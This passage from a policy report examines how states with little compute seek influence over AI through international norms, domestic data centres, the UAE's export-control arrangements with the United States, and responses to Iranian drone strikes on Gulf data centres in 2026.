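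The EU had no model of its own with hacking skills comparable to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it depended on the companies for access. In May 2026 OpenAI had offered the EU access to its model as part of a cybersecurity plan, while the Commission was still in talks with Anthropic and could not say whether it would get access, KFGO reported. The American order against Fable 5 in June showed that access could also depend on the American government. At a hearing on 14 July, members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over frontier models, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

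Europe lacks such a model partly because it has too little compute, though money, talent and the American companies' head start also matter. Although the EU can ban the sale of unsafe models in Europe, it cannot require developers to offer good ones there.

### Norms led by states with little compute

States can also try to influence AI through non-binding international agreements. Anyone can propose one, and a government can sign without having a data centre. The main examples differ in whether the United States and China took part.

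| Norm or body | Who joined | Who stayed out or objected | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Nearly 50 governments, including the United States | China and Russia, though both accepted similar G20 principles | Several laws use the OECD's definition of AI |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI (2025) | The General Assembly created them by consensus | The United States later voted against appointing the panel | No clear change by developers |
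| The Hague call to action on military AI (2023) | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited, and Israel | No clear change |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI (2024) | 61 states, including the United States | China | No clear change |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI (2026) | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China | Too early to tell |

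Under the OECD principles, governments and companies should make AI transparent, safe and accountable. The principles' clearest effect is on the wording of laws. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in almost the same terms as the OECD, which makes it easier for companies to tell which countries' rules apply to them.

The OECD runs a scheme in which developers report how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. About twenty organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, filed reports in the first round in 2025. The scheme has improved disclosure, but reporting is voluntary and the companies write their own reports. The United States helped create both the code and the OECD's AI principles, so they are weak evidence of what states with little compute can achieve without American support.

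At the UN, smaller states have more votes but less influence over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual meeting for governments to discuss it. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American vote did not stop the panel, but the panel's role is to inform governments, and it has no power to inspect a laboratory or require a safety test.

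The EU now hopes for something stronger, and in November 2026 it renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Democrats had just won both chambers of the US Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss the subject with them. The EU is waiting for US politics to shift, which shows how much a global agreement depends on the government with authority over most frontier developers.

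### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023. Under the resulting declarations, states should keep humans responsible for the use of force and test military systems properly. The declarations do not ban autonomous weapons.

Support has not grown steadily. The Seoul blueprint was endorsed by 61 states, or 32% of the UN's 193 members, close to the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect pressure on the rest to build. Only 35 states, or 18%, signed in A Coruña, Spain. The declarations had different texts, so a state that signed one and not the other may not have changed its mind, but losing the United States was a serious setback.

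The two countries had more success at the UN. In December 2024 they secured a General Assembly resolution on military AI, with 159 votes in favour and Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked states for their views. This put the subject on the UN's agenda but did not commit any army to change its weapons.

The Seoul blueprint called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and two months later, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. The summit probably did not persuade Washington, because the United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022. It is also hard to credit the summit with Xi's agreement, because China had declined to endorse the blueprint.

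The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how little these declarations restrict a powerful military. The United States had endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts, yet in 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons. That rejection did not necessarily violate the declarations, because they let each state decide what responsible use means.

More compute would not give the Netherlands or South Korea much more influence over American or Chinese weapons. The main obstacles are that neither the United States nor China wants to accept limits the other might ignore, and that compliance is hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles and find landmines, but an army can change how much a drone decides for itself with a software update that outsiders cannot see.

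## What other countries gain by building their own data centres

A government can inspect a data centre on its own territory without asking another state for permission. This is one reason many governments without leading AI developers want data centres at home. India's official policy is to host them domestically to protect national interests, and Canada has a "sovereign AI compute strategy". How much control a data centre gives its host country depends largely on who runs it and who supplies it.

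### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues studied this in 2024 by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They read the web pages that Perplexity found instead of relying on its summaries, and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. For each project they recorded 26 details, including its cost, purpose and operator. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

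Researchers found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Few sources gave the number of chips, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | about 0% |
| Domestic, in countries other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
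| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but these included many of the most expensive. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed GPUs.

The largest gap in the data is that 36% of investment has no known operator, partly because planned projects may not have chosen one. The American share was 75% among investments with a known operator, but could be from 48% to 84% of the whole sample. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share at about 53%, but this seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them, it is about 49%.

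The sample may be unrepresentative, because a search for "sovereign" projects is more likely to find those that governments publicise than ordinary private data centres, and because China discloses little about its data centres. Richardson and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, but their data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

They also estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. They took an estimate that 54% of it was on American soil and added the American-operated share of the rest:

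0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

The 54% comes from a count of very large data centres of all kinds. A calculation for AI could instead use Epoch AI's estimates that 72% of recently added compute is in the United States and 10% in China. If American companies run 56% of the remaining 18%, the United States could claim authority over about 82% of the total. Both results are rough and cover claims of authority, not actual control.

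### A request for data held in Frankfurt

An American-run data centre in Germany falls under both countries' jurisdiction. Germany can claim jurisdiction under the territorial principle because the building is on German soil, and the United States can do so under the nationality principle because the operator is American.

Suppose a German hospital keeps its staff's emails with an American cloud company in Frankfurt, and American prosecutors investigating a fraud want one employee's messages.

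1. The prosecutors obtain a warrant from an American judge and serve it on the company in the United States.
2. The CLOUD Act requires the company to hand over data it controls, even if the data are in Frankfurt.
3. EU privacy law also applies, and it restricts the transfer of personal data to foreign authorities. By obeying the American warrant, the company may break European law.
4. The company can comply, ask the American court to narrow or cancel the warrant, or refuse and risk a penalty. The two governments may also have an agreement that settles the conflict.

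A company with most of its staff and assets in the United States has strong reasons to obey an American court. If the hospital had used a German company with no American business, the prosecutors would normally have had to ask the German authorities for help.

The hospital could also encrypt the emails and keep the only key, so that the company would have nothing readable to hand over. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model usually can't process encrypted data.

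### What a host government can and cannot do

The host has most power over what is physically on its territory.

| What the host can do | What it gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tax the site | Revenue from a building that is hard to move | A say over the owner's other sites |
| Inspect it | Evidence of power use, equipment and security | Readable data, if customers have encrypted them |
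| Seize the machines | Hardware that may work for years | Passwords, technical support and replacements |
| Cut off the electricity | An immediate stop to all computing there | A way to keep local customers' services running |

A country that hosts data centres cannot make replacement chips, force a foreign company to supply software updates or overrule another state's export licensing decisions. It also cannot keep a foreign model available against the developer's will, as other countries discovered when Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026. Cloud companies can also withdraw services on their own initiative, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it ended an Israeli military unit's access to one of its cloud services.

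A host can therefore stop a data centre much more easily than it can take one over. Seizing one would also discourage suppliers from sending more chips, so a government could probably do it only once.

### American chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has accepted dependence on American suppliers in return for large amounts of computing power. G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is leading plans for a 5-gigawatt campus with American partners. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, costs about $30 billion. To get advanced chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

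In July 2026 BIS set out who in the UAE could receive these chips without a licence. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the exemption to government agencies, certain American companies, and two Emirati ones. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names the Emirati companies as G42 and its cloud division, Core42, and lists eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

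The two Emirati companies will lose their exemption after 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. BIS has not explained how they could become US companies, which might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. American export control experts had never seen such a clause, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) reports that June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the companies' current status without restructuring them.

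Becoming American would damage G42's business, because the company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa computing power they can use under their own laws, outside American jurisdiction. If G42 were American, US warrants could reach its customers' data, as in the Frankfurt example. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the company's pitch. Much of G42's hardware is already under American jurisdiction, since the company had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

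The UAE has some leverage in return. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington, while Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. But little of this leverage comes from hosting data centres. In the rule, BIS justified the UAE's better treatment mainly by its military partnership, its investments and its help during the war with Iran, so a poorer country with an identical campus could not expect the same terms.

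### European capacity and European providers

The EU wants Europeans to own more computing power. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and aimed to raise €20 billion for them. Even if each chip were three times as fast as an H100, the five sites would equal about 1.5 million H100s, less than a third of what Google owned at the end of 2025. The gigafactories would probably need American-designed chips, so they would reduce dependence on foreign data centre owners more than on foreign chip suppliers.

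Choosing European cloud providers would help with a different problem, American warrants for data held by American companies. Those companies have responded with "sovereign" services. Amazon planned to invest €7.8 billion in a European Sovereign Cloud that keeps customers' data in the EU, and Microsoft completed a similar "EU Data Boundary" in 2025. France's digital minister called such arrangements "sovereignty-washing", according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. The criticism is fair where the provider remains subject to American law, because moving the data to Europe does not change who controls the company. The services still help European regulators by making the machines easier to inspect.

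Europe also has difficulties unrelated to foreign control. In the study by Richardson and colleagues, about a quarter of projects in France, Ireland and the Netherlands had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations, compared with 12% worldwide. Dutch projects repeatedly ran into environmental rules. The comparison is approximate because setbacks may be reported more often in countries with more press coverage.

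### Pooling resources and bargaining for access

Countries without the EU's budget or the Gulf's wealth can try to negotiate access to someone else's machines. OpenAI and its partners promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority at the Stargate Norway data centre, with spare capacity going to customers elsewhere in northern Europe. This priority could help Norwegian users during an ordinary shortage of computing power, but it would not help if Washington ordered the supplier to cut everyone off.

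Small states can also combine their demand and expertise. Singapore and Rwanda led work on an AI guide for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, and presented it at the UN in September 2024. The guide encourages members to act together, but a joint document is much easier to agree on than a joint data centre, because countries sharing a data centre must decide where to put it and who can use it in a crisis. Even the Gulf states, which are wealthy neighbours, are each building their own infrastructure. Yasir Atalan of CSIS told EnterpriseAM that they would need to treat it as a shared regional project.

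A government may get more for its money by building a model for its own needs. Singapore's SEA-LION reportedly works better in Indonesian languages than leading companies' models. A country can own such a model and run it on modest hardware, though it still needs chips.

Of the three strategies, hosting American campuses probably brings the most computing power soonest. European ownership gives better protection against foreign demands for data, but is slow and requires a lot of public money. Access agreements are the cheapest but also the easiest for a supplier to break.

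### Sovereignty as a product

Some of the strongest advocates of sovereign AI are the companies selling it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that "every country needs sovereign AI", and by the end of 2025 the company was working on such projects with more than ten governments. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* warns that this lets suppliers define sovereignty in ways that suit them. A government that buys these systems to gain independence may end up committed to one company's chips, software and training courses.

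In India, for example, Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers. Their skills are useful but also make it easier for their employers to keep buying from Nvidia. The company recommends its NeMo software for building sovereign models, and licences for commercial use start at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, licences for a data centre with 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year on top of the hardware.

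The paper compares this with foreign oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, presented its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country, much as Nvidia now describes its work with governments. Britain's Anglo-Iranian Oil Company used complicated royalty formulas to keep negotiations focused on technical details rather than on who should control the oil. When governments later nationalised the industry, they still depended on foreign experts, because local workers had mostly learned to operate the equipment rather than design it. A government buying AI infrastructure should therefore ask whether its own engineers will be able to modify and repair the system without the supplier.

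The comparison with oil fails in an important way, as the paper partly acknowledges. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, so host governments had something the companies could not get elsewhere. A data centre can go almost anywhere with enough electricity, and its most valuable parts are imported. Nationalisation would also give an AI host much less than it gave the oil states. An oilfield can produce for decades after a government nationalises it, while the chips in a seized data centre would be too old to train top-tier models within about four years.

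The comparison with oil fits data somewhat better. A country's health records or recordings of its minority languages may exist nowhere else, so a government could refuse to share them unless it gets something in return. But a developer can keep using its copy of the data after the agreement ends, whereas an oil company loses access to any oil it has not yet extracted.

### What partial control is worth

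Partial control can be enough for many public services. A tax office or hospital does not need the world's best model, and it can run an open-weight one on machines inside the country. Those machines would keep working for years if foreign suppliers stopped deliveries. A government needs far less hardware for this than for training frontier models.

UAE government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS set an end date for G42 and Core42's exemption but not for the agencies' exemption. The state can therefore plan its own services with more confidence than G42, its leading AI company, can plan its business, although BIS could still change the rule.

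Supporters also expect hosts to gain bargaining power. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf will become more autonomous over time by making itself part of America's computing infrastructure. Some American critics worry about this. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment opposed large American AI data centres in the Middle East even before the war, because they would make the United States depend on other countries for something vital to its economy and security. But most AI compute is still in the United States, so any one host has limited leverage. It would have more if developers filled their American sites and could not quickly replace the capacity they use abroad.

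### Data centres as targets in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage (Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, Associated Press, 2026). Banking apps and business services in the region stopped working. Later that month, drone attacks disrupted Amazon's Bahrain service again (*Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, Arab News, 2026).

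Amazon groups its data centres into regions with at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another. If one building fails, others can usually take over. This protects well against a local fire or power cut, but a war can damage several zones at once. In September Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was still offline.

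The UAE normally has strict rules that keep domestic companies' data in the country. After the strikes, it let some organisations move data abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. Rules that protect data from foreign governments can leave a small country without a safe backup. One possible solution is a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad where the host country agrees that the visiting state's law applies. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were already exploring the idea when the war began, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026).

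The war has not stopped investment in the Gulf. Construction has continued on AI projects worth more than $100 billion, although insurance costs have risen sharply, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In September Microsoft announced plans to spend more than $10 billion on technology in the Gulf by 2030, of which $2 billion was new. The research firm DC Byte counted 233 data centres in the Gulf and found in March that the conflict had affected only a handful. DC Byte gave large and small sites equal weight, and it did the count before Amazon knew how much data it had lost.

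New commitments are less certain. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further in the region. OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of the UAE campus's capacity, but more than six months after the strikes it had not signed a lease, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" on its work with the UAE. The war may not be the only reason for the delay.

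The attacks have also changed what the UAE plans to build. Officials are likely to spread most of the 5-gigawatt campus across the country, and they are considering underground sites, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, Reuters' sources said. The first phase is going ahead at its original site, which Iran's armed forces threatened in a video in April. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Each gigawatt costs at least $50 billion including the chips, according to the Wall Street Journal, so the full campus would cost at least $250 billion before these protections.

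Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect armed forces to treat important AI data centres much as Cold War planners treated airfields and missile silos. Iran's strikes showed that cheap drones can disable expensive computing infrastructure for months. The facilities it hit provided ordinary cloud services, so the strikes did not show the effects of losing a major AI training site. Egypt hopes to attract some of the business that the Gulf may lose, and two companies there have committed an initial $400 million to data centres.
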